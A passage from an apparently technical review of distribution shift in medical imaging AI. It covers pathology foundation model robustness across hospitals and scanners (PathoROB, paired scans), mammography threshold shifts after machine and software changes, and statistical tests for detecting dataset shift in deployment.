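LiveCodeBench tests models on programming problems from successive months. Its public results cover 28 models and 1,055 problems from May 2023 to April 2025. Thomas and colleagues found that the most recent month's score predicted the next month's with an average error of 8.5 points, compared with 15.5 for the average of all past months. Memorised problems could have caused this 45% reduction, so they repeated the test with all scores calculated only from problems dated after each model's cutoff. The error was still 39% lower with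 the most recent month's score than with the average.

An error of 8.5 points is large, but each month has only about 44 problems. A model that solves half of all such problems could easily score seven points too high or too low in one month by chance. Adding questions every month keeps a benchmark current, but the monthly scores are imprecise unless each month adds many questions.

FreshBench, by Zhu and colleagues, takes its questions from dated papers, news articles and Wikipedia edits, so its makers can extend it as new text appears. Prior and colleagues report that some models tested on it did better on older material, while others favoured recent information too strongly. They also report that newer models were more capable overall, but their performance often declined faster on material from after their release.

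A newer model whose score declines faster may still score higher than an older one. The size of the decline also depends on how the questions are written, as Zhang and Stadie (2026) found when they compared scores before and after training cutoffs. Testing several models on the same new questions helps show whether those questions are harder, because harder questions would also lower the scores of models with later cutoffs.

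## Tests across hospitals and repeated scans of the same specimen

When a model is used at a new hospital, the patients are different, the laboratory may cut and stain tissue differently, and the scanner may come from another manufacturer. A test on the new hospital's images measures the combined effect of these changes. To measure acquisition shift alone, researchers scan the same slides on several machines, which keeps the patients, the tissue and the correct answers the same.

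### Camelyon17 and the variation between training runs

Camelyon17, the tumour dataset in WILDS, contains 455,954 small image patches from lymph-node slides at five hospitals. A model must decide whether each patch shows a tumour. Koh and colleagues trained models on patches from some of the hospitals and tested them on patches from another. Accuracy fell from 93.2% on held-out patches from the training hospitals to 70.3% at the new hospital.

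The 70.3% is an average across training runs, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points. If the scores follow a bell curve, about one run in six would score below 64% and one in six above 77%. Reporting only the best of five runs would then raise the expected score to about 78% with no change to the method.

This variation makes it hard to rank training methods. Group DRO averaged 68.4%, 1.9 points below ordinary training. If its scores vary as much as those from ordinary training, a single Group DRO run would beat a single ordinary run about 42% of the time, and distinguishing a 1.9-point difference from chance would take nearly 90 runs of each method. CORAL scored 10.8 points below ordinary training, but with only three runs of each method, even that difference would be barely distinguishable from chance.

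Most newer pathology systems pass patches through a foundation model and train a small classifier on its features, instead of training a whole network for each task. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, tested 20 such models on 20,400 Camelyon patches. They classified each patch by a majority vote among the patches with the most similar features. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on tumour and normal tissue, was between 93% and 99%. These scores are not comparable with the 70.3% in WILDS, because a patch's nearest neighbours could come from its own hospital. The same voting method also identified the hospital with a balanced accuracy between 91% and 100%, so the features contain a lot of information about which hospital an image came from.

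### How PathoROB measures robustness

A model can carry information about hospitals without using it to make a diagnosis. Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology*, therefore built PathoROB, a benchmark that compares how strongly tissue type and hospital shape a model's features. Its four datasets contain about 100,000 patches from 28 tissue classes and 34 medical centres. The main score, the *robustness index*, takes four steps:

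1. Run every patch through the foundation model to get its features.
2. For each patch, find the $k$ other patches with the most similar features. For Camelyon, $k$ is 11.
3. Count the neighbours with the same tissue class from a different hospital ($B$, for biology), and those with a different class from the same hospital ($H$, for hospital).
4. Add up these counts over all patches and calculate

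$$\text{RI}=\frac{B}{B+H}.$$

The index ignores neighbours that share neither tissue class nor hospital. It also ignores those that share both, because either could have made the features similar. A score of 1 means that all the remaining neighbours share the tissue class, and a score of 0 means that they all share the hospital.

Take three tumour patches from one hospital, each with 11 neighbours. The numbers are invented.

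| Patch | Tumour, same hospital | Tumour, other hospital ($B$) | Normal, same hospital ($H$) | Normal, other hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 7 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 25 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The index is $4/(4+4)=0.5$, so hospital and tissue class have equal influence. An index of 0.5 does not mean that half the diagnoses are wrong, because a majority vote among the neighbours would classify all three patches correctly, by 10 to 1, 11 to 0 and 8 to 3.

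The danger arises when hospital and diagnosis are correlated in the training data. If a classifier's training data contain only normal tissue from this hospital and only tumours from the others, the 25 tumour neighbours from the same hospital are missing, and only the neighbours counted in the index remain. Patch 1 is still classified correctly, by 3 to 1, but patch 3 is now called normal, also by 3 to 1. Patch 2 loses all 11 of its original neighbours, so its classification depends on patches further away. BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where several of PathoROB's developers work, describes a real error of this kind, in which a model confidently called a clearly malignant patch normal because the patch came from a hospital associated with healthy tissue.

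### What PathoROB found

All 20 foundation models that Kömen and colleagues tested had robustness deficits. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (Ebbert and Della Corte, 2025) reports that their robustness scores ranged from 0.463 to 0.877. Models with more training data tended to score higher (correlation 0.692), as did models trained on images together with text. Models with low scores tended to lose more performance on other hospitals' images. Correcting the stain colours or adjusting the features afterwards reduced the risk of errors but did not remove it.

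An earlier version of the index was a ratio in which a value above one meant that cancer type had more influence than hospital. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen, 2025) reports this ratio for ten models, of which only Virchow2 scored above one.

The table gives results from Grisi and colleagues for eight models on the Camelyon patches. The first two columns are balanced accuracies in per cent, and the last is the share of patches with at least one neighbour that counts towards the index.

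| Model | Tumour or normal | Hospital | Robustness index | Patches that count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenBio-PathFM | 98.3 | 92.7 | 0.84 | 38% |
| Virchow2 | 98.8 | 95.7 | 0.81 | 31% |
| CONCH | 97.1 | 95.4 | 0.66 | 36% |
| DINOv2-B (ordinary photographs) | 91.9 | 91.2 | 0.56 | 68% |
| UNI2-h | 98.6 | 98.6 | 0.52 | 13% |
| UNI | 98.2 | 99.9 | 0.11 | 10% |
| Phikon-v2 | 95.4 | 99.9 | 0.02 | 17% |
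| Hibou-L | 97.1 | 100.0 | 0.01 | 12% |

The index is a poor indicator of accuracy when images from the same hospitals are available for comparison. CONCH and Hibou-L recognise tumours equally well, although their indices are 0.66 and 0.01. DINOv2-B has a higher index than 12 of the 20 pathology models but recognises tumours less accurately than any of them.

The last column shows another weakness. For most patches, all 11 neighbours have the same tissue class and hospital as the patch, so it contributes nothing to the index, like patch 2 in the example. On average, the first neighbour that counts is about the 149th nearest. The patches that contribute also differ between models, so two models' indices may describe different parts of the dataset.

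Grisi and colleagues propose scoring each patch by comparing its average distance to the five nearest patches of the same tissue class from other hospitals with its average distance to the five nearest patches of another class from the same hospital. This margin is positive if the same-class patches are closer. It ranks the models almost as the index does, with a correlation of 0.95, but it also shows how many patches are at risk. The margin was zero or negative for 9% of patches with GenBio-PathFM and for 99% with Hibou-L. Models with higher typical margins lost less accuracy when a classifier could use the hospital as a shortcut.

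Features that strongly reflect an image's origin can still support good diagnosis. Ebbert and Della Corte compared seven foundation models on nine prostate biopsy slides from a single hospital, training on eight slides and testing on the ninth. HistoEncoder had the highest diagnostic accuracy on new slides, 59.7%, although its features also identified the slide of origin best, with 90.3% accuracy. Virchow2's features identified the slide with 81.0% accuracy, but its diagnostic accuracy on new slides was only 47.2%. HistoEncoder was trained specifically on prostate tissue, which may have helped it more than its sensitivity to individual slides hurt it. With only nine slides the ranking is uncertain, but the result supports measuring diagnostic accuracy as well as the index.

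### The same slides on five scanners

PathoROB cannot separate the effects of a hospital's scanner, staining and patients. *Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models* (Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) isolated the scanner's effect by digitising 384 breast cancer slides from one Stockholm hospital on five scanners. Two of the scanners were the same Hamamatsu model, which provided a control.

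They compared 14 networks, 13 of them pathology foundation models. For each network, they trained classifiers on slides from a separate American collection, TCGA, and tested them on all five scans of the Stockholm slides. Three of the five tasks were to predict tumour markers used in choosing treatment, and the other two were to predict the tumour's grade, once with two classes and once with three. They repeated the training ten times for each task and measured AUROC, whether the classifier gave a patient the same class on every scanner, and whether its probabilities stayed the same.

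AUROC stayed largely stable. On tumour grade, most models did somewhat worse with the Grundium Ocus20, which has half the magnification of the other scanners, but the differences were within the margins of error.

The predicted classes were less stable. Thiringer and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement expected by chance. It ranged from about 0.4, for Phikon-v2 on the marker HER2, to 0.85, for CONCHv1.5 on the oestrogen receptor. If a model classified half of all slides as positive, a kappa of 0.4 would mean that its predictions differed between two scanners for 30% of patients, and 0.85 would mean 7.5%. Only 8.8% of the patients were HER2-positive, so a model could also achieve high agreement trivially, by classifying nearly everyone as negative on every scanner.

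The probabilities shifted systematically between most pairs of scanners. A small invented example shows why AUROC misses this:

| Patient | Correct answer | Probability, scanner A | Probability, scanner B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Negative | 20% | 10% |
| 2 | Negative | 40% | 25% |
| 3 | Positive | 55% | 42% |
| 4 | Positive | 80% | 70% |

On each scanner, the model scores the two positive patients above the two negative ones, so AUROC is 100% for both. But with a threshold of 50%, the model finds both positive patients on scanner A and only one on scanner B. Any fixed threshold, such as the one at which mammography software raises an alarm, can have this problem when the scanner changes.

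*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026), which introduces a training method called SPECTRA, cites this result as a shift in calibration. Thiringer and colleagues only compared the probabilities from one scanner with those from another, not with how often patients had the predicted condition. Their comparison still implies a calibration error, because the patients are the same on both scanners. If the average predicted probability is 49% on one and 37% on the other, at most one can match the true share of positive patients. The comparison does not show which average is wrong, and both could be.

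*Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* also measured how much predictions vary when the same tissue is scanned on different machines. Carloni and colleagues scanned 323 lung cancer specimens on six scanners and predicted whether each tumour had a mutation in the gene EGFR. For each specimen, they divided the standard deviation of the six raw scores by the absolute value of their mean. This ratio averaged between 0.32 and 0.45 for the five foundation models tested. The ratio depends heavily on how close the scores are to zero. Scores of 0.1 and 0.3 give a ratio of 0.5, while scores of 2.1 and 2.3, which are just as far apart, give about 0.05. A few borderline cases could therefore account for much of the average.

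### Systems whose results change little between scanners

Some pathology systems perform similarly on different scanners. *Generalisation of automatic tumour segmentation in histopathological whole-slide images* tested a model that outlines tumours, using slides from one group of patients that were scanned on five scanners. The model's average Dice score ranged from 82.9% to 84.6% across the scanners. In *AI-assisted histomorphological stratification of endometrial cancer*, AUROC differed by less than one point between two scanners for both foundation models tested.

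These results are consistent with those of Thiringer and colleagues, who also found that AUROC changed little. The endometrial cancer result does not show whether the probabilities shifted. *Validation of MSIntuit as an AI-based pre-screening tool for MSI detection* is more informative because it compares the scores themselves. MSIntuit screens for a genetic feature of bowel cancer that affects treatment. When the same slides were scanned on two scanners, its AUROC was 88% both times, its scores had a correlation of 0.98, and the average difference between them was 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. Other machine-learning methods tested on the same slides had correlations as low as 0.70. A system's scores can therefore be stable across two scanners, though the result may not hold for a third.

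*Real-world deployment of a fine-tuned pathology foundation model* reports how a model that predicts a lung cancer mutation performed across scanners and hospitals. On slides from one hospital group, its AUROC was 87.0%, 87.7% and 88.4% on three scanners. At two other institutions, it was 77.2% and 80.8%. Changing the institution thus had a much larger effect than changing the scanner, perhaps because the patients, the staining or the way laboratories tested for the mutation also differed. But each of the two other institutions supplied fewer than 100 slides, so chance could explain part of the difference.

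### Unfamiliar scanners and poor scanners

A model may do worse on images of the same tissue from a new scanner, either because its training data included no images from that scanner or because the new images are harder for any model to read.

In *Quantifying the Scanner-Induced Domain Gap in Mitosis Detection*, Aubreville (2021) trained models to find dividing cells in breast cancer slides from four scanners. Models trained on the scanner they were tested on had an average F1 score of 68.3%, while models trained on one other scanner averaged 32.5%. Both groups were tested on the same scanners, so unfamiliarity with the scanner, rather than harder images, probably caused most of the difference.

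*Mind the Gap* (2022) tested tumour-outlining models on images from several scanners. All the models did worst on the same scanner, even those whose training data included images from it. Training on several scanners narrowed the differences in performance but did not eliminate them. A hospital with such a scanner might gain more from buying a better one than from retraining the model.

The effect of changing scanners also depends on the type of image. *The Impact of Scanner Domain Shift on Deep Learning Performance* (2024) examined 14 combinations of dataset, task and scanner in radiology, and performance fell in 11 of them. The average drop was largest for MRI, moderate for X-rays and minimal for CT. A likely reason is that the same tissue can look very different under different MRI settings, while CT values have a more fixed relation to the tissue.

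Researchers can rescan a glass slide freely, but every CT scan exposes a patient to more radiation. They can instead scan a *phantom*, a manufactured object that imitates part of the body. A phantom of the brain's arteries, for example, could contain artificial aneurysms (bulges in a vessel wall) of known size, and researchers could scan it at many radiation doses and process each scan with several reconstruction settings. Because they know where every aneurysm is, they can count a program's misses and false alarms without relying on a radiologist's opinion. Radiologists can also read the same scans. If they miss the same aneurysms as the program at low doses, the images probably lack the necessary detail, but if only the program misses them, the problem is in the program. A phantom has one fixed anatomy and does not move, so a program's error rates on it may differ from those in patients.

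### Where hospital tests and repeated scans agree

Both designs show that foundation models are sensitive to how an image was made, and the rankings of models by sensitivity partly match. CONCH, CONCHv1.5 and H0-mini were among the more robust models on both Camelyon and the Stockholm slides, and Phikon-v2 was near the bottom on both.

Virchow2 is the main exception. It had one of the highest robustness indices on Camelyon, but Thiringer and colleagues found its features among the least consistent between scanners. This may be because the two tests require different levels of detail. On Camelyon, a tumour patch only needs to be closer to other tumours than to normal tissue from the same hospital. The Stockholm slides all show breast cancer, and one test was to find the same patient's slide among 384 from another scanner. For one pair of scanners, CONCHv1.5 succeeded for 81.8% of patients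 and Phikon-v2 for 25.8%. A change of scanner could shift the slides' features enough to match them to the wrong patients, but not enough to make tumours look like normal tissue.

There is also evidence that scanners cause much of the hospital effect in Camelyon. Three of its five hospitals used the same scanner model, and the other two each used a different one. Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, plotted Phikon-v2's features and found that patches from the three hospitals with the same scanner formed a single cloud, while the other two hospitals each formed their own. If laboratory differences such as staining were the main cause, the three hospitals should have separated too. But the other two hospitals may also have stained their slides unusually, so the plot does not prove that scanners caused the separation.

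Different studies can reach opposite conclusions about the same model. CONCHv1.5 was one of the most consistent models on the Stockholm slides, but *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* found that its accuracy dropped noticeably when a classifier was trained on slides from one scanner and tested on slides from another. The classifiers in that study were trained on 112 tumours, eight for each of 14 diagnoses, all scanned on one machine, whereas Thiringer and colleagues trained theirs on slides from more than 40 sites. A classifier trained on a single scanner cannot learn which features vary between scanners, so the training data may explain the drop as well as the foundation model does.

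In the same study, UNI-v2 remained highly accurate on all scanners, although Thiringer and colleagues found that its features shifted more between scanners than those of almost any other model. Features can shift a lot without crossing a classifier's decision boundary, so the size of the shift is a poor substitute for measuring the change in accuracy.

### Simulated changes in colour, stain and brightness

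Few hospitals have the same slides scanned on five scanners, but anyone can simulate colour differences by altering images. The most careful simulations use measured values. In *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation*, Schoenpflug, van den Berg and colleagues (2026) choose real staining conditions as targets and alter test images to match them. They tested 306 models, and AUROC varied across these conditions by 0.7 to 7.9 points, depending on the model. More accurate models were not reliably more robust, so someone choosing a model would need to measure both accuracy and robustness.

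Such a simulation keeps the tissue the same, as repeated scanning does, and can cover stains that no available laboratory uses. It can show that a model is sensitive to a particular change in colour. But real scanners also differ in their lenses, resolution, compression and image-processing software, and a simulation includes only the differences its designers thought of. Park and colleagues' brightened hand X-rays have the same limitation.

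An experiment with grey images suggests that colour is only part of the problem. *A systematic evaluation of grayscale conversion methods for mitigating color variation* trained models to grade cell abnormality on slides from an Aperio scanner, then tested them on slides from a Hamamatsu scanner. The colour model's F1 score fell from 71% to 39% for moderately abnormal cells and from 44% to 14% for severely abnormal ones. The best grey-image models reached 37% and 45% for severely abnormal cells but did no better than the colour model for moderately abnormal ones, at about 40%. If the scanners had differed only in hue, removing it should have helped with both. The grey images could still differ in brightness, contrast and sharpness.

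Correcting colours can also remove useful information. In the endometrial cancer study, adjusting all slides to a common stain colour lowered average AUROC from 75.3% to 70.1% for one foundation model and from 76.1% to 68.8% for another.

As with ordinary photographs, robustness to simulated changes may not carry over to real ones. Ebbert and Della Corte altered their nine prostate slides with colour changes, noise, a 20% change in stain strength and other modifications. When they combined all the alterations, the two Virchow models lost the most accuracy on new slides, although Virchow2 is one of the most robust models in PathoROB. UNI2's accuracy rose slightly. The combination also included rotations and other changes unrelated to differences between hospitals, so the resulting ranking need not match PathoROB's.

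A hospital with even a few slides scanned on both its old and new scanners can check how realistic a simulation is. It can alter the old scanner's images to imitate the new scanner's, run the model on them, and compare the predictions with those on the new scanner's real images of the same slides. If the predictions differ, the simulation does not reproduce some difference between the scanners that affects the model.

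### Training on paired scans

Paired scans can also be used for training. The usual approach rewards a model for giving similar features to the same tissue on different scanners and different features to different tissue. Without the second part, a model could achieve perfect consistency by giving every image identical features, which would be useless for telling tissues apart.

Carloni and colleagues added a small network to each of their five foundation models and trained it in this way while it learned to predict the EGFR mutation. On new specimens, the variation between scanners fell by 8 to 69%, and AUROC rose by one to three points. But all six test scanners had also supplied training pairs, so this result does not show that the method works on an unseen scanner. They also trained with only some of the scanners and tested on all six. Training with three scanners reduced the variation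 by 27%, and adding more helped up to five. Pairs of similar scanners from one manufacturer helped least, so the diversity of the scanners seems to matter as well as their number.

SPECTRA tests unseen scanners more directly. It adjusts the foundation model itself, using a public dataset of tissue samples with 13 stains and seven scanners. The developers left three stains and two scanners out of training, then tested whether each model could find the matching image of a piece of tissue among 256 candidates. When the scanner changed, the seven models' success rates were 75.2–97.8% before adjustment and 99.1–99.7% after. When the stain changed, they were 56.0–83.0% before and 88.3–93.1% after.

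Some comparisons in this test paired two familiar scanners with a new stain, but 43 of the 73 possible pairs include at least one new scanner. If all pairs counted equally, the success rate on those 43 would be at least 98% even if every error occurred among them, so the training clearly helped with unseen scanners. But the test used the same pieces of tissue as the training, so it does not show that the models would do as well on new tissue.

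There is some evidence of improvement on new tissue and in new hospitals. SPECTRA raised the average robustness index of all seven models, by 0.05 to 0.37, but its developers used the same index to decide when to stop training, which makes the gains look larger. Average AUROC rose by 0.9 to 3.8 points on classification tasks that they did not use for this decision, taken from a separate cancer collection called CPTAC. Filiot and colleagues fine-tuned ten foundation models and raised the average index from 0.72 to 0.87. Their training data included none of the five Camelyon hospitals, yet Phikon-v2's index there rose from 0.02 to 0.70, while the original Phikon's rose only from 0.01 to 0.24. Filiot and colleagues have not published details of their training data or objective, so it is unclear whether the fine-tuned models had already been trained on images from the types of scanner used in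 those hospitals.

Fine-tuning did not reliably improve calibration. With SPECTRA, calibration error on a set of standard pathology tasks rose for four of the seven models. In the study by Filiot and colleagues, it rose for five of the ten models and fell for the other five. These figures measure calibration on ordinary test images, not the shift between scanners that Thiringer and colleagues found. A fine-tuned model could give the same patient the same probability on every scanner and still be overconfident on all of them, so a hospital would need to check both calibration and consistency across scanners.

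SPECTRA also lowered scores on one classification dataset drawn from TCGA in 20 of 21 comparisons, by an average of five points. In TCGA, each site code belongs to one combination of hospital and cancer type, so recognising the hospital helps a model predict the cancer type. A model that loses this shortcut should score lower even if it identifies tissue features equally well. The fine-tuning may instead have removed useful biological detail, partly because the images with different stains came from neighbouring slices of tissue whose cells are not exactly the same. Testing the models on hospitals that each supply every cancer type would help distinguish these explanations.

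A few labelled slides from the new hospital may be as useful as paired scans, which need no diagnostic labels. *Evaluating Computational Pathology Foundation Models for Prostate Cancer Grading under Distribution Shifts* (2024) tested classifiers across two sites and found that adding even a small share of slides from the target site to the training data rapidly improved performance. These slides reflect the new hospital's patients, staining and scanner, whereas paired scans of old slides can teach a model only about the scanner.

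## Evidence from systems in clinical use

Benchmarks test the shifts that researchers thought to include. Records from hospitals and screening programmes also contain changes that nobody planned to study, such as a software update on an X-ray machine, and show how many patients each change affected. But these records are harder to interpret than benchmark scores, partly because several things often change at once.

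Labels also arrive late, because a woman whose mammogram looks normal may have a cancer that only becomes apparent years later. Measured performance therefore depends on how long researchers wait for diagnoses. *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography* (Schurz, Solander and colleagues, 2025) reports that Swedish radiologists' sensitivity was 93% for cancers diagnosed within a year of the mammogram, but 54% for those diagnosed within three years.

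Clinicians' reactions to a system's output also change the records. If a program wrongly clears a mammogram, nobody may look further, and the error may go unrecorded. A correct early warning of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, may look like a false alarm if a doctor then gives antibiotics and the patient recovers quickly. The Epic Sepsis Model, which gives hospital staff such warnings, is a well-known case outside imaging. In a 2021 commentary, Habib, Lin and Grant argued that it "falls short" and stressed the need for external validation, or testing a model on data from places not involved in its development. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, cite the commentary in arguing for alarms that warn users when a model's performance drops too far.

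Researchers can avoid this feedback by running a program on real patients' images without letting its output affect care. Most of the studies below did this, either on stored images or silently alongside normal care. They show how a shift changes a program's output, but not how it would have affected patients' treatment.

### Thresholds moved between manufacturers

In the VAIB study, named after the platform that holds the images, Schurz and colleagues ran three commercial cancer-detection programs on mammograms taken in three Swedish regions between 2008 and 2019. The data included 7,790 examinations of women with cancer and 38,509 of healthy women, weighted to match the real frequency of cancer.

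Each program gives a mammogram a score, and a threshold determines which women it would recall for further tests. Schurz and colleagues set the threshold so that the program found cancers at the same rate as two radiologists reading together. They then set the threshold on images from one manufacturer's machines and applied it to images from another's. The table gives the change relative to a threshold set on images from the same manufacturer's machines as the test images.

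| Program | GE threshold on Philips images: cancers found | GE threshold on Philips images: false-positive rate | Philips threshold on GE images: cancers found | Philips threshold on GE images: false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-1 | +33% | +442% | −30% | −78% |
| AI-2 | +11% | +63% | −13% | −39% |
| AI-3 | +33% | +436% | −33% | −70% |

A 442% increase means 5.4 times as many false positives, and a 78% decrease means less than a quarter as many, so the two errors are similar in size even though the percentages look very different. AI-2 was much less sensitive to the change of manufacturer than the other two programs.

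Some of the effect may come from differences between regions rather than between machines, because one region used Philips machines and the other two used GE. The women's ages and breast density were similar across regions, but the programs also performed differently between the two GE regions. The radiologists may also have differed, and each threshold depended on how many cancers the radiologists found.

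A mismatch in age had a smaller effect. When Schurz and colleagues set the threshold on women aged 40 to 49 and applied it to women of all ages, the programs found 19 to 36% more cancers, and the false-positive rate rose by 130 to 232%. With a threshold set on women aged 70 to 74, the programs found 2 to 9% fewer cancers, and the false-positive rate fell by 11 to 26%.

### How a small shift in scores changes recalls

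These large changes do not require a large shift in scores. Suppose healthy women's scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the scores of women with cancer follow the same curve with a mean of 2.5. A threshold of $t=1.645$ recalls 5% of healthy women. If a new machine adds $\delta$ to every score, the shares recalled become

$$\text{healthy: }1-\Phi(t-\delta),\qquad \text{cancer: }1-\Phi(t-\delta-2.5),$$

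where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve below $x$. The table applies this to 1,000 women, eight of whom have cancer.

| Shift in every score | Healthy women recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 16 | 5.1 |
| 0 | 50 | 6.4 |
| +0.5 | 125 | 7.3 |
| +1.0 | 257 | 7.7 |

A rise of half a standard deviation in scores multiplies unnecessary recalls by 2.5 but adds only about 14% to the cancers found. Few healthy women score above the recall threshold and many score just below it, so a small rise moves many of them above it, while most women with cancer are already there. The proportional increase in unnecessary recalls is larger for stricter thresholds. If the threshold originally recalled 1% of healthy women, the same rise would multiply their recalls by 3.4.

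AUROC is 96% in every row, so it would not reveal the shift. A hospital would soon notice an upward shift because it creates extra work. A downward shift reduces the work, so the program may seem more efficient even though it misses more cancers.

### A software upgrade in Scotland

De Vries, Colosimo and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance*, documented an upward shift of this kind. They ran Mia, a commercial program, on 55,916 mammograms that a Scottish screening service had taken between 2016 and 2019 on five machines of the same model. Mia's AUROC was still 95%, but at the developer's preset threshold it would have recalled about 48% of the women, compared with the 5% whom the service recalled.

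The developer then chose a new threshold for the site, but this revealed another problem. Mia's recall rate jumped on four of the machines, each on a different date. Image metadata showed that each jump coincided with a software upgrade on that machine. Monthly recall rates were 8 to 13% with the old software and 24 to 39% with the new. A change in season or population would probably have affected all the machines at once, so the staggered dates are strong evidence that the upgrade caused the jumps.

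Human readers performed about as well on the new images as on the old ones. The first reader's sensitivity was 85% before the upgrades and 88% after, and specificity stayed at about 95%.

Separate thresholds for the two software versions brought Mia's recall rate down to 13.0% on test data. Mia would have found 277 of the 303 cancers that screening detected, compared with 261 for the first human reader, who recalled 5.4% of women. Setting the second threshold was difficult because the data contained few cancers from after the upgrades, so the developer needed 35 more. At this service's detection rate, finding 35 cancers takes about 4,300 screenings, so a clinic that has just upgraded may have to wait months to set a reliable threshold.

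### Newer machines in London

Google's mammography program had a similar problem when it ran silently at 12 London screening sites in the winter of 2023–24. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues had set its thresholds using images from about 2016 (*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, 2026). In the first two weeks, the program flagged 11.3% of women for recall at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader.

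Learning which women had cancer would have taken years, so Kelly and colleagues used the recall rate as a guide and raised the program's thresholds. They wanted its recall rate to be at most two percentage points above the first reader's. The program's rate fell to 6.7% at the first service, which met this goal, but only to 10.0% at the second, where the first reader's rate was 4.7%. AUROC was 98%, the same as on older images.

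Newer machines probably caused part of the increase. In the older images, the program recalled 10.9% of women screened on a newer Hologic model and 6.3% of those screened on its predecessor. The Scottish service used the newer model, but Mia's developer had calibrated the program on the older model. Kelly and colleagues could not attribute the whole increase to the machines, because they found that human readers had become more specific since 2016 and that the mix of cases had changed.

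The study also shows that checking a program's performance in small groups can take a long time. Kelly and colleagues estimate that a reliable comparison with human readers needs 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers in each group, such as an ethnic group. They found 73 cancers among 9,266 women, so at that rate each group would need about 19,000 to 25,000 screenings.

### When a new threshold is not enough

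Recalibration works well if a new machine raises or lowers all scores by a similar amount, but less well if the machine also makes cancers harder for the program to distinguish from healthy tissue. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) tested a commercial program on 22,673 Swiss mammograms. With one threshold for all machines, it flagged 23.5% of mammograms from Siemens machines, 22.7% from GE and 5.0% from Philips. It missed 12 of the 33 screen-detected cancers on Philips images, compared with 2 of 62 on Siemens and 2 of 20 on GE.

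Separate thresholds reduced the overall share of mammograms flagged from 18.6% to 12.7%, but the program still missed 8 of the 33 cancers on Philips images. Blum and colleagues suggest that some programs may be unsuitable for some machines. Their figures may be slightly optimistic because they chose and tested the thresholds on the same mammograms.

Philips images received lower scores than GE images in Switzerland, but the Swedish results imply the opposite. The two studies used different programs and may have used different machine models. A hospital therefore cannot assume a correction for one program will work for another, even if both read images from the same manufacturer's machines.

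### Monitoring at the Mayo Clinic

Changes in a hospital can also stop a program from running at all. The Mayo Clinic uses 17 imaging programs that it developed itself, which together run more than 10,000 times a week. In *State of the AI*, Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026) report that weekly runs of one program, which maps nerve pathways in the brain, fell to zero. Staff had changed the text label for a type of MRI scan, so the hospital's software no longer sent those scans to the program. Counting the runs revealed a fault that no test of accuracy would have detected.

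Usage records can also be misleading. Radiologists at the clinic can accept, reject or send back the results of some programs. A sudden rise in these responses for one program came from a single new user, who was looking for another program's results and responded to the wrong ones by mistake.

Clinics use control charts to decide when a change needs investigation. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (2022) describes these charts, which plot a measure over time with limits for its normal variation and trigger an alarm when a value falls outside them. Suppose a program usually recalls 11% of women and a machine screens 760 women a month. Chance alone would give the monthly recall rate a standard deviation of about 1.1 points, so limits of three standard deviations would be roughly 8% and 14%. The recall rates of 24 to 39% recorded after the Scottish software upgrades would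 have triggered an alarm in the first month.

### Comparing batches of images

A control chart detects only changes in something the hospital already measures. A more general approach compares a batch of recent images with a reference batch from the data used to validate the model. It can find changes that detectors for single images miss. If the share of elderly patients doubles, no individual image is unusual, because the validation data already included elderly patients. Koch, Schürch and colleagues therefore argue in *Deep Hypothesis Tests Detect Clinically Relevant Subgroup Shifts in Medical Images* (2023) that subpopulation shifts require tests on groups of images.

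One option is to compare the model's outputs on the reference and new images. For each class, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions of predicted probability. Suppose the largest gap for pneumonia is ten points, with 90% of reference images and 80% of new images having a predicted probability below 20%. With 2,000 reference images, a single test at the 5% significance level requires a gap of about 14 points if the new batch has 100 images and about 5 points if it has 1,000, so the ten-point gap would trigger an alarm only with the larger batch.

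Another option is to compare image features. The *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) uses a similarity function $k$, which is close to 1 for two images with similar features and close to 0 for very different ones. If $z_1,z_2$ are the features of two reference images and $z'_1,z'_2$ those of two new images, then

$$\text{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}[k(z_1,z_2)]+\mathbb{E}[k(z'_1,z'_2)]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(z_1,z'_1)].$$

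If both batches come from the same distribution, images are as similar between batches as within them, and the result is about zero. The test then shuffles the images between the two batches many times and recalculates the result each time, which shows whether a larger value could be due to chance.

Roschewitz and colleagues found with mammograms that output tests are better at detecting changes in prevalence, while feature tests are better at detecting changes of scanner. A pneumonia model gives more high probabilities when more patients have pneumonia, but a new scanner may hardly affect its outputs. On chest X-rays, output tests detected fewer than 5% of changes in the ratio of men to women, no more than the expected rate of false alarms. With 1,000 Spanish chest X-rays, the feature test detected all the changes in sex ratio and scanner but only 65% of the changes in prevalence. The two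 tests together detected nearly all the changes of all three kinds.

Features from networks trained without labels worked best, even when the training images were only ordinary photographs, probably because these features are not tied to one diagnosis. Roschewitz and colleagues also cite *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* (Koch, Baumgartner and Berens, 2024), an earlier study of retinal images in which tests based on MMD did worse than tests on outputs.

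Output tests can still help detect scanner changes. The Scottish upgrade roughly tripled Mia's recall rate, which any comparison of outputs should reveal. Roschewitz and colleagues' mammography model estimated breast density instead of detecting cancer, and one of their scanner tests reduced the main scanner's share of examinations only from 79% to 55%. These differences could explain why its outputs changed less.

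### Identifying the kind of shift

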